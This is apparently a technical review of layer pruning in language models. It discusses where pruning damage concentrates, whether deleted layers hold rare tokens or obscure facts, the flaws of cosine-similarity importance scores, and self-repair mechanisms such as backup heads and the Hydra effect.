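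Breaking the divergence down by token shows directly how concentrated the damage is. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReCal* for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct after removing about a quarter of the parameters. They ran the intact and pruned models on texts the intact model had written, then sorted the tokens of each text into five equal groups by KL divergence. The fifth with the highest divergence accounted for 81 to 83 per cent of the total under all three pruning methods they examined. These methods narrowed the feed-forward networks and kept every layer, so the figures may differ for layer removal.

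Some concentration is inevitable when tokens are grouped by damage. The figures after recovery training are more informative because the tokens stayed in their original groups. For one pruning method, training reduced the mean divergence of the worst-hit fifth from 2.11 to 0.63 nats, but those tokens still accounted for 69 per cent of the remaining divergence.

Jiang and colleagues also used the measurements to choose what to prune, giving the worst-affected tokens more weight in the calibration set. Before any recovery training, the pruned Qwen3-8B solved 25.7 per cent of AIME problems from three years, compared with 2.2 per cent under the standard procedure. After the same recovery training, the scores were 48.5 and 41.7 per cent. The weighting may not explain all of the improvement, because the new calibration set also contained full solutions, while the standard one had only prompts.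 After recovery training, the new procedure also led to lower scores than the standard one on an instruction-following test, in all eight combinations of model and pruning method.

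## Do removed layers carry rare words and little-known facts?

Jiang and colleagues found that when they pruned Qwen3 models, most of the change in predictions fell on a small share of tokens. Rare words and little-known facts could plausibly be affected, because common tests would hardly detect their loss. A layer could then be useful without any benchmark score showing it. The evidence for this is mixed. Pruned models do forget facts, but in the most direct test so far, they usually lost a larger share of their accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

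### Rare tokens and rarely mentioned facts

A rare token is a vocabulary entry that seldom occurs in text. A rarely mentioned fact appears in few documents but may be expressed in common tokens. For example, few texts mention that an obscure chess player was born in London, but "London" is a common token. Conversely, a rare surname is easy to predict the fifth time it appears in an article, because the model can copy it from earlier in the text.

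Common tests include few rare words or little-known facts. Gupta and colleagues counted how often each token in the vocabularies of four open models appears in English Wikipedia, then divided the tokens into four groups by frequency.

| Tokens | Share of the text, per cent |
|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 23–25 |
| Next 90 | 16–20 |
| Next 900 | 16–21 |
| All others | 35–40 |

The last group makes up 38 per cent of token occurrences, spread over tens of thousands of different tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each of them occurs on average once in about 130,000 tokens. A text of that length, used for a perplexity test, would contain many of them only once or not at all.

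In the letter format of MMLU, the model answers with a letter from A to D, so it never has to produce a rare word. Exam questions also tend to cover facts that many textbooks repeat. Even 14,000 questions cover very little of what a model may have learned about minor people and places.

### Predictions at different depths

Gupta and colleagues studied how predictions develop from layer to layer with the tuned lens, which they also used in their work on multiple-choice answers. For the state h after layer l, the lens computes

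prediction = softmax( W × norm(A_l h + b_l) )

Here norm is the model's own final rescaling step and W is its own output matrix. The lens adds a matrix A_l and a vector b_l for each layer, trained to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction.

The researchers gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B passages from Wikipedia that were cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first in about 10 per cent of early predictions and roughly 40 per cent of final ones.

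Later layers replaced most early guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, they replaced almost 80 per cent of the first layer's guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly all of those outside the top 1,000. Gupta and colleagues explain that the early layers have gathered little context, and without context the most frequent tokens are the best guesses.

The lens might be biased towards frequent tokens, since they dominate its training. To check this, Gupta and colleagues trained another lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. A simpler lens with no trained map gave the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reject that result because other work has found that the simpler lens decodes early states badly.

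They also recorded the average layer at which the model's final choice of token first ranked highest. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

One test of factual recall used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". One-token answers first became the top-ranked prediction around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. The later tokens of a longer answer needed fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer reached the top rank around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

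These averages cover only questions that the model answered correctly. When the model answered wrongly, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more depth than a one-token answer. The experiment did not compare well-known facts with obscure ones, and correctly answered questions probably over-represent well-known ones. The contrast between nouns and determiners does not isolate the effect of rarity either, because nouns are harder to predict from grammar alone.

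### From lens readings to deletion

A lens reading shows only when a linear map can decode a token, so it does not establish that the layers just before layer 25 contain the facts or that deleting those layers would erase them. An earlier layer may have retrieved the fact, and a later one may have put it into a form that the lens can read. The reading also describes the intact model. If someone deletes layer 22 of a 32-layer model, ten later layers still process the result, and they might complete the answer or ruin one that was already readable.

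The early-exit experiments by Gupta and colleagues are closer to deleting layers. They stop the model at a chosen layer and output the lens's top prediction, which amounts to replacing all later layers with a trained linear map. At layer 10, this prediction was almost twice as likely to match the full model's when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. Stopping there therefore changes a larger share of the content words than of the function words and punctuation.

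This cut is much larger than is usual in pruning, though. Stopping at layer 10 removes about two-thirds of a 32-layer model, including the last layer, which pruners usually keep. The experiment also uses the same lens as the readings, so some mismatches may come from errors in the lens rather than from the missing layers.

### Rare cases in pruned networks

Evidence from image recognition supports the idea that pruning harms unusual cases most. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed individual weights, rather than whole layers, from image classifiers during training. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

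| Weights removed, per cent | Overall accuracy, per cent | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.68 | |
| 30 | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50 | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70 | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90 | 72.60 | 637 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the overall accuracy. At the 5 per cent significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would qualify by chance. The count at 30 per cent pruning is barely above that, but the counts at higher pruning levels are far above it. At 50 per cent pruning, overall accuracy had fallen by less than a point, but accuracy on individual classes had changed noticeably.

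Hooker and colleagues say that pruning impairs accuracy on the "long-tail of less frequent instances", but their evidence points at least as much to difficulty as to rarity. They found the images for which the most common answer differed between pruned and intact models, and had people compare a sample of these with other images. The affected images were more likely to have a wrong or inadequate label (20 per cent, against 9 per cent of the others), to show several objects (59 against 40 per cent) or to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44 against 9 per cent).

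A similar ambiguity arises in a study of language models. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) pruned individual weights from RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them. They then trained a small classifier to predict each token's part of speech from the model's internal vectors. To compare rare and common tokens, they formed five groups with similar total counts in RoBERTa's training text. The group with the most common tokens contained only 5 different tokens, and the group with the rarest contained about 600,000. The rarer the tokens, the more accuracy fell after pruning.

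The extra loss on rare tokens could arise because pruning erased the model's knowledge of them, or because the classifier was trained on few examples of many of them. Nikoulina and colleagues separated tokens that were rare in the model's training text from tokens that were rare in the classifier's. For tokens common in the classifier's data, accuracy stayed nearly constant until 40 per cent of the weights were gone, even if the tokens were rare in the model's. Accuracy fell more for tokens rare in the classifier's data, even if they were common in the model's. Tokens rare in both fell further behind only at 70 per cent pruning. At moderate pruning, the extra loss on rare tokens thus seems to come largely from the classifier.

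It is also unclear whether a model has separate mechanisms for rare tokens. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy tokens from earlier in a sequence. For each of four token-frequency bands, they searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that can do most of the task. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and looked different. But connections found only for one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The result may not extend to rare words that a model has to supply from memory, because in copying the rare token is already in the prompt.

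### Facts in pruned models

For facts, the clearest evidence again comes from removing individual weights. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They compared the models' recall of information from training with their ability to learn from the prompt. The table shows the share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 per cent of its original value.

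| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Memory | 30 |
| WebQuestions, question only | Memory | 40 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting document | Document or memory | 50 |
| NaturalQuestions with a supporting document | Document or memory | 60 |
| Questions with a document that gives a made-up answer | Document | 70 |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | Examples in the prompt | 60 |

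The task with made-up answers is especially useful because recalling the true fact doesn't help. The models could still extract an answer from the prompt long after their recall of facts from training had begun to decline, which is consistent with what Jaiswal and colleagues found on trivia questions.

Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes. Deleting a quarter of a model's layers also deletes roughly a quarter of its weights, so the model could lose some facts simply because it is smaller, whichever layers are deleted. Such a loss would show that the deleted layers contributed something, but not that they specialised in facts.

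In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue that even weights close to zero hold knowledge that a model needs for harder tasks. When they removed the smallest weights from the chat model Vicuna-7B, its performance fell more on questions that required it to write out a fact than on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The two tests differ in both content and format, so the comparison cannot show whether the model lost the facts or could still pick them out from a list of options.

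A second experiment by Yin and colleagues gives better evidence that the small weights matter. They trained RoBERTa models on specific tasks with the small weights either removed or frozen. Only the remaining weights could change in both cases, so the small weights' stored values were the only difference. Freezing up to 70 per cent of the weights did no visible harm even on the harder tasks, whereas removing them lowered performance considerably. Allowing the removed weights to grow back during training did not close the gap. They call the damage irreversible, which is too strong, because they tried training only on the tasks themselves and not longer training on general text.

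None of these experiments sorted facts by how well known they are. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) did, using PopQA and Head-to-Tail, two sets of factual questions that cover both popular and obscure subjects. Its compression methods included ShortGPT and another layer-dropping method, so it directly tests whether removing layers reduces accuracy most on little-known facts. For each group of questions, it calculates retention, which is accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before, and then subtracts the retention for all questions together.

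On PopQA, the compressed models generally still answered questions about popular subjects more accurately than questions about little-known ones, but their accuracy on popular subjects usually fell by a larger fraction. On Head-to-Tail, the differences were smaller and depended more on the method. ShortGPT was among the methods where accuracy on little-known facts held up clearly better than average, while the other layer-dropping method showed no consistent pattern.

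This counts against the simple prediction that obscure facts go first, although low starting scores make retention hard to interpret. In an invented example, accuracy falls from 60 to 45 per cent on popular facts and from 10 to 8.5 per cent on obscure ones, so retention is 75 per cent for popular facts and 85 per cent for obscure ones. But if 5 points in each group came from lucky guesses, such as naming a large country, and pruning left those guesses unchanged, the order reverses. Actual knowledge then fell from 55 to 40 points for popular facts, a retention of 73 per cent, and from 5 to 3.5 points for obscure ones, a retention of 70 per cent. An overall score would hide the loss of obscure facts in any case, because the intact model knew so few of them.

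### Passages learned by heart

Language models can also recite some passages from their training data word for word. This depends on details of particular texts, and ordinary benchmarks rarely test it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, examined how removing attention heads that look redundant affects recitation. They trained an on/off switch for every head, with a penalty for each head left on, and kept the setting with the best loss on Wikipedia text relative to the intact model.

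The intact GPT-2-XL could continue 5,540 training passages exactly for 32 tokens. After pruning switched off 729 of its 1,200 attention heads, it could continue only 473 of them, although its perplexity on other passages from the same collection improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, lost about 37 to 39 per cent of their heads, and their exact continuations fell from 20,000 to 2,875 and 3,500. Anyone who looked only at perplexity would have judged these heads useless or slightly harmful.

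The drop in recitation may overstate the underlying change. The test set contained only passages that the intact model reproduced perfectly, so the count could not rise. A passage also fails if a single token differs. If the pruned GPT-2-XL predicted each token correctly 92.6 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 0.926^32, or about 8.5 per cent, of the passages, which is the share it kept. The improvement in perplexity is also partly due to the method, which selected the heads to suit that kind of text.

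But the model's confidence fell more on memorised passages than on others. The average gap between its top two predictions fell from 7.68 to 3.86 logits on memorised passages, and from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages.

Removing the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82 and reduced the exact continuations even further, to 330, so the heads chosen by the switches do not seem to be a special store of memorised text. Removing the chosen heads did little harm to the model's predictions of Wikipedia text, but it did make the model recite fewer passages.

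In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) restricted attention in one layer at a time so that each position could attend only to itself, and left the feed-forward network in place. The effect depended on the layer's depth. In GPTNeo-1.3B, restricting a layer in the last quarter of the stack sharply reduced verbatim recitation of training text while benchmark scores hardly changed, but restricting an early layer made the model incoherent. The effect on recitation was weaker in larger models, up to Pythia-12B.

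Menta and colleagues suggest that some of these late layers contribute "almost exclusively to memorization", because scores did not fall on ARC-Easy and PIQA, two tests they class as reasoning. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they could have missed other damage. Scores fell more on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

### The case for knowledge in shallow layers

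Gromov et al. and Song et al. both place knowledge mainly in the shallow layers. If they are right, removing deep layers should erase few facts, rare or common. Much of their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Even with the same scoring, though, Song et al. found that losses on MathQA extended into the middle layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, while those on HellaSwag did not.

Tests with written answers more strongly support the view that facts do not depend on particular deep layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed single layers in four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing critical layers, such as layer 23 in Qwen, reduced accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80 per cent. No layer stood out on the trivia test TriviaQA, where the largest drops were 10 to 30 per cent.

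A loss of that size from removing one of about 30 layers is still substantial. If facts were stored mainly in early layers, removing those layers should lower scores the most, so the even pattern does not favour shallow storage. The pattern would fit equally well if many layers each contributed a little, or if other layers could partly make up for the missing one. TriviaQA scores also combine famous and obscure facts, so the average could hide a larger loss on either kind.

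*Minitron-SSM* (2025) reports a similar contrast after retraining. The researchers removed between 4 and 26 of the least important layers from Nemotron-H 8B, a model whose layers each contain only attention, a feed-forward network or Mamba, an alternative to attention. They then trained the shortened models on 126 billion tokens. Mathematics and programming scores fell significantly, but scores on knowledge benchmarks were largely unaffected, so the deleted layers were largely replaceable for the knowledge benchmarks. However, the models could have relearned lost facts from so much text, and common facts would have come up far more often than obscure ones.

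The lens results and the case for shallow storage can both be right. Early and middle layers may retrieve a fact, while later ones raise its first token above competing words. A model that loses some of those later layers might still pick the right answer from a list but fail to write it unaided, because it would need those layers to express the fact even though they don't store it.

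## Does a layer that changes its input only slightly contribute only slightly?

Like Block Influence and angular distance, many pruning methods measure only how far a layer turns the residual stream. They call the layer redundant if it turns the stream very little, without testing what the layer is for. *GatePrune* (2025), a method for removing attention parts, says explicitly that high cosine similarity means a part changes the state very little and is "highly redundant".

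Removing a layer whose output always equals its input changes nothing. But a layer that changes its input only slightly may still contribute a lot, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. The weights of later layers make them sensitive to changes in some directions and not others.

### A small change that carries the whole signal

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and its state is (100, 0) on entry to layer A. The layer adds (0, 1), so the state becomes (100, 1). The cosine similarity between the two states is

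(100 × 100 + 0 × 1) / (100 × √10,001) = 0.99995

The state has turned by about half a degree. Layer A's Block Influence is 0.00005, so a similarity-based method would delete it early.

A later layer, B, reads only the second coordinate, multiplies it by 200 and adds the result to the same coordinate. The state becomes (100, 201). For a text with the opposite answer, layer A adds (0, −1) and the final state is (100, −201), so the two answers are easy to distinguish. Although layer A changes the state only slightly, removing it leaves layer B with nothing to amplify, and the final state is (100, 0) for both texts, with no information about the answer.

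Layer B has a Block Influence of about 0.55 on the first text, although it only enlarges what layer A supplied. Rescaling the state before each layer, as real transformers do, does not fix this problem with the score, because it shrinks both coordinates by the same factor and layer B can compensate with larger weights.

The score can also overstate a layer's contribution. Suppose the stream has a third coordinate that no later computation uses, and a layer's only change is to write 500 there. The state turns by almost 80 degrees, but the layer has no effect on the output.

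### How bad the error can get

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that a layer can have an arbitrarily low similarity score and still be essential to a model's accuracy. Their score works like Block Influence, so a low score marks a layer as unimportant. They showed that for any set of distinct labelled texts and any positive number ε, there is a transformer with at least three layers that labels every text correctly, but labels every text wrongly if a middle layer with a score of exactly ε, the lowest in the model, is removed.

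The construction requires later layers to amplify the small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also requires some dimensions of the state to be irrelevant to the prediction, so that the other layers can make large changes there and get high scores without contributing to the answer.

A simplified version of the proof uses three coordinates. The model gives the correct label if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second. The states below use numbers chosen for convenience.

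| Step | State afterwards | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and takes 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

Without layer 2, the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the label is wrong. Without layer 1, the final state is (101, 1, −100) and the label is still right. Pruning by the scores would keep layer 1 and delete layer 2, even though only layer 2 is needed for the right label.

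The theorem shows only that such models can exist. Hinostroza and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and the proof doesn't show how often training produces anything similar. The fall to zero accuracy is also partly due to the design. In the full proof, the last layer always slightly raises the score of a wrong label, so the model picks that label once the real signal is gone. If a trained model lost its signal, its accuracy would more likely fall to chance.

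### Similarity and measured damage

Hinostroza and colleagues tested the similarity score on trained Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models with 32 layers each. They removed single layers and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They then compared this change with the score, leaving out the first two and last two layers.

| Model | Correlation | Share of variation explained, per cent |
|---|---|---|
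| Pythia | −0.46 | 21 |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5 |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2 |

The negative sign looks odd, since a higher score is supposed to mean a more important layer. It makes sense if a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, because layers that turned the state further then had more negative values. The score therefore points in the right direction, but weakly. (The last column is the square of the correlation.)

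The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured correlations. The omitted layers at both ends are clearly important, and including them might have raised the correlations. Accuracy measured on a limited number of questions also contains sampling error, which weakens its correlation with any score. But people who prune models mostly choose among the middle layers, so a similarity score would have to be useful there.

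Hinostroza and colleagues also report that similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. This figure exaggerates the error because they counted a rank as right only if it matched exactly. Shuffling 28 layers at random would give the wrong rank 96.4 per cent of the time. Even so, they class 53.6 per cent of all the rankings as substantially wrong.

The clearest single failure is layer 16 of OLMo. Its similarity score marks it as unimportant, but removing it cost 66 per cent of accuracy on average across the ten datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model fell to chance. The 66 per cent is probably a share of the accuracy above chance, since the paper defines its measure of damage that way:

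relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

If either difference is negative, it counts as zero. On this reading, a model that scored 80 per cent on a four-option test would fall to about 44 per cent.

Layer 16 must therefore be active, and Hinostroza and colleagues see it as an example of a snowball effect in a real model. That is plausible, but their evidence is a low score together with a large loss. They did not check whether the layer's small change grew as it passed through the later layers.

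Similarity scores also hardly differ from one dataset to another, while the damage does. Removing OLMo's layer 14 cost about 41 per cent of accuracy on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics instructions, and about 1 per cent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. No score that stays the same across tasks could predict both results. (On these two datasets, accuracy means predicting the last token of each text, so the figures do not measure whether OLMo could solve the problems.)

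### Why late layers look similar to their inputs

Similarity scores have a bias that favours deleting late layers. The score depends on how large a layer's addition is relative to the state it joins. If r is the length of the addition divided by the length of the state, and the two are perpendicular, then

score = 1 − 1/√(1 + r²), or roughly r²/2 when r is small

If the stream is ten times as long, the same addition gets a score about a hundred times lower.

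Suppose the stream starts with length 10, and each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the current state. After n layers the stream has length 10√(n+1), and the nth layer's score is 1 − √(n/(n+1)).

| Layer | Length of stream on entry | Length of addition | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.293 |
| 8 | 28 | 10 | 0.057 |
| 16 | 40 | 10 | 0.030 |
| 32 | 57 | 10 | 0.015 |

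Every layer adds a vector of the same length to the final state, yet the first layer's score is 19 times the last layer's. A method that deleted the lowest-scoring layers would start with the last layer.

The lower scores reflect a real decrease in how much each addition affects the next layer's input. That input is rescaled, so an addition to a long stream makes up a smaller share of it. But all 32 additions are the same size in the final state.

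*Prune&Comp* found that the state grows at every layer of two LLaMA models, so some of this bias probably affects their layers' scores, though the paper does not make the connection. Real layers write vectors of different lengths, and a deep layer that writes a longer one can still score high. Some researchers argue that the state's growth also makes deep layers less effective. That would be a separate effect from the bias in the table, which changes only the score.

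Cosine distance ignores length, so a layer that stretches the state from (100, 0) to (170, 0) scores exactly zero. If we delete that layer, the next layer's input has the same direction as before, but its output is added to a state of length 100 instead of 170, so it is 1.7 times as large relative to that state.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, suspect that similarity-based pruning is unpredictable partly because cosine similarity ignores length. As they removed more layers with ShortGPT, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B stayed relatively stable, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 and LLaMA3.1-8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number. They combined cosine similarity with a measure of how far each layer moves the state, weighting the two by perplexity on a small sample of text.

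The improvement on LLaMA2-7B is less convincing than it looks from the summary figures. With a quarter of its layers removed, the model kept 88.5 per cent of its average score under ShortGPT, 91.4 per cent when the added measure was the average squared distance, and 88.7 per cent when it was the average absolute change per coordinate. The 91.4 per cent figure depends on one of the ten tests, a pronoun task called WSC, where the score rose from 37.5 for the intact model to 60.6 for the pruned one. Without WSC, ShortGPT's average would be higher than the squared-distance version's, at 44.0 against 43.0. Length may well matter, but this comparison does not show that adding it to the score solves the problem.

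### Choosing layers by measured accuracy

Choosing the wrong layers to remove can also make a model look more fragile than it is. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K fell as soon as they removed any layers, and inferred that deeper layers matter for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B but chose layers differently. They tried removing each layer in turn, deleted the one whose removal left accuracy highest on the task's training questions, and then did the same with the shortened model.

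With layers chosen this way, LLaMA-3-8B stayed above 75 per cent on HellaSwag after losing 22 per cent of its layers, compared with about 79 per cent when intact. Its GSM8K score held up through the removal of about two layers. Some of the earlier method's fragility therefore came from deleting the wrong layers.

The new method used a different measure and also removed layers one at a time instead of as a single block. The drop on HellaSwag also became less abrupt when the researchers removed layers one at a time by cosine similarity. A separate comparison used the same removal procedure for every method. Each method removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, recalculated its scores after each deletion and used each test's own training questions. None of the models received recovery training.

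| Test | Intact | Chosen by cosine | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 66.3 | 84.0 |
| MMLU | 65.1 | 44.1 | 63.0 |
| Average of eight tests | 70.0 | 59.5 | 67.5 |

Choosing which layers to remove by accuracy improved scores greatly on MMLU and BoolQ but by only 2 points on HellaSwag. At this level of pruning, a poor choice of layers explains most of the loss on MMLU but little of the loss on HellaSwag.

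The accuracy-based score measures whether a layer is dispensable for a task, so it can be no more sensitive than the benchmark used to test that task. All eight benchmarks in this comparison are multiple-choice and scored by likelihood, so a layer that the model needs only to produce an answer in words could score as irrelevant on all of them.

The choice of layers also transfers poorly between tasks. When Hinostroza and colleagues selected layers using the training questions of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the shortened model scored 79.1 per cent on PIQA but 27.8 per cent on MMLU, close to chance. None of the seven other tests' training sets produced a model that scored above 50.5 per cent on MMLU. When they used C4 web text, again measuring accuracy at predicting the last token, the shortened model averaged 50.2 per cent over the eight tests. Selecting layers by cosine similarity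 on the same text gave an average of 59.7 per cent.

Recovery training removed most of the difference at this level of pruning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, the retrained models averaged 60.5 with layers chosen by accuracy and 59.6 with layers chosen by cosine. With half the layers gone, leaving less of the model to adapt, the averages were 42.2 and 31.2, so the choice still mattered. The reported scores come from the best of ten rounds of training, as judged on the test questions, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

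Cosine similarity remains popular partly because it is quick to compute. One pass over the calibration text scores every layer, whereas measuring accuracy takes a separate pass for each layer. Pruning a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B took 9 minutes on average with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy.

### Different methods, different redundant layers

Which layers look redundant depends on the pruning method as well as the calibration measure. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, compared five pruning methods on LLaMA-2-7B without recovery training. The table lists the first three layers that each method removed from the model's 32, and the resulting model's scores. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

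| Method | What it measures | Layers removed | MMLU | PIQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 45.6 | 79.1 | 5.47 |
| Magnitude | Size of the layer's weights | 7, 6, 11 | 26.8 | 76.4 | 7.01 |
| Taylor | Estimated effect of the weights on the loss | 29, 28, 27 | 42.2 | 75.7 | 7.74 |
| ShortGPT | Turn in the state across the layer | 27, 26, 25 | 45.6 | 76.4 | 7.43 |
| SLEB | Perplexity after removing the layer | 14, 23, 11 | 33.8 | 77.3 | 6.47 |
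| FuseGPT | Turn in the final state after removing the layer | 11, 8, 27 | 32.0 | 77.5 | 6.55 |

The five methods selected 11 different layers in total, and no layer appears in all five lists. Removing each method's layers also did a different kind of damage. Removing ShortGPT's layers left the MMLU score intact but raised perplexity more than removing SLEB's, which lowered the MMLU score by almost 12 points.

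Removing each chosen set of three layers raised perplexity, so each set contained at least one active layer. The scores don't show that every layer contributes meaningfully, although Wang and colleagues take the disagreement between methods as a sign of this. Methods can disagree simply because some of them are bad, and the size of a layer's weights is a crude guide to what it does.

Even two methods based on cosine similarity can produce very different results. *Prune&Comp* tested ShortGPT's layer-by-layer score and the block version used by Gromov and colleagues on LLaMA-3-8B. With five layers removed and no repair, the average perplexity on three text collections was 28.7 with ShortGPT's score and 27.6 with the block version. With seven removed, it was 58.4 with ShortGPT's score and 2,839 with the block version.

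The pattern of similarity also depends on the model. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* compared the input states of every pair of layers, not just neighbouring ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, high similarity occurred mostly among nearby layers, and the average cosine similarity over all pairs was about 0.45. In Qwen3-8B, high similarity extended across much of the stack, and the average was about 0.62. The paper notes that high similarity does not necessarily mean that two layers perform the same function.

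It then compared its own choice of seven layers with those of SLEB and another method that selects by perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods removed layers 10, 25 and 26. In Qwen3-8B, they shared only layer 20. Within each model, the paper's own method chose the same seven layers when the researchers varied the amount, length and source of the calibration text. A method's ranking can therefore be repeatable and still differ from another method's.

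Agreement between pruning methods does not show that the layers they select do nothing. Wang and colleagues found that ShortGPT and SLEB, which measure different things, both selected layers 12 to 18 of the 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing those seven layers lowered the model's MMLU score from 74.2 to 27.9 per cent.

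## Can later layers hide what a removed layer was doing?

Removing a layer and measuring the drop in performance avoids the weaknesses of similarity scores, but the drop depends on the remaining layers as well as the removed one. If later layers compensate for part of the loss, the model may keep most of its performance even though the removed layer was doing useful work. Researchers have studied this compensation, called self-repair, mainly by ablating single attention heads, or the attention or feed-forward part of a layer, and checking the prediction of one token.

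### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Here the logit is that of the correct next token, and the direct effect is what the head's own output adds to it. Suppose a head adds 0.5. The researchers replace its output with the output it gives on unrelated text, which adds about zero, so the direct effect changes by −0.5. If nothing else responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. But it falls by only 0.2, so

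self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The rest of the model has made up for 60 per cent of the loss.

This is a net figure, so if some later components add 0.4 and others lose 0.1 because their input has changed, the result is 0.3. It is negative when the logit falls by more than the head contributed, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage rather than repair.

The measure covers only a component's direct effect on the output, so it misses most of what early layers contribute, because they affect the output mainly through later layers.

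### Backup heads and copy suppression

The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. If Mary and John are at a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

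Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the researchers called "name movers", attend to the right name and copy it to the output. The researchers ablated all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although the researchers had expected the model to fail. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers".

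These heads were already active in the intact model, where four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

Another part of the repair comes from heads that normally make the right answer less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of these, head 7 in layer 10. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers may favour "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. This improves the model's predictions across ordinary text, but in the sentences about Mary and John the head lowers the right name's logit.

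Ablating the name movers leaves this head with less to suppress, so it lowers the name's logit less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. This head and a similar one in layer 11 account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

Copy suppression shows that self-repair can occur without a dedicated repair mechanism. The head does the same thing before and after the ablation, and the compensation is a side effect.

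### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 32 layers. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated the attention part or feed-forward network of one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They measured how much each later component contributed to the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

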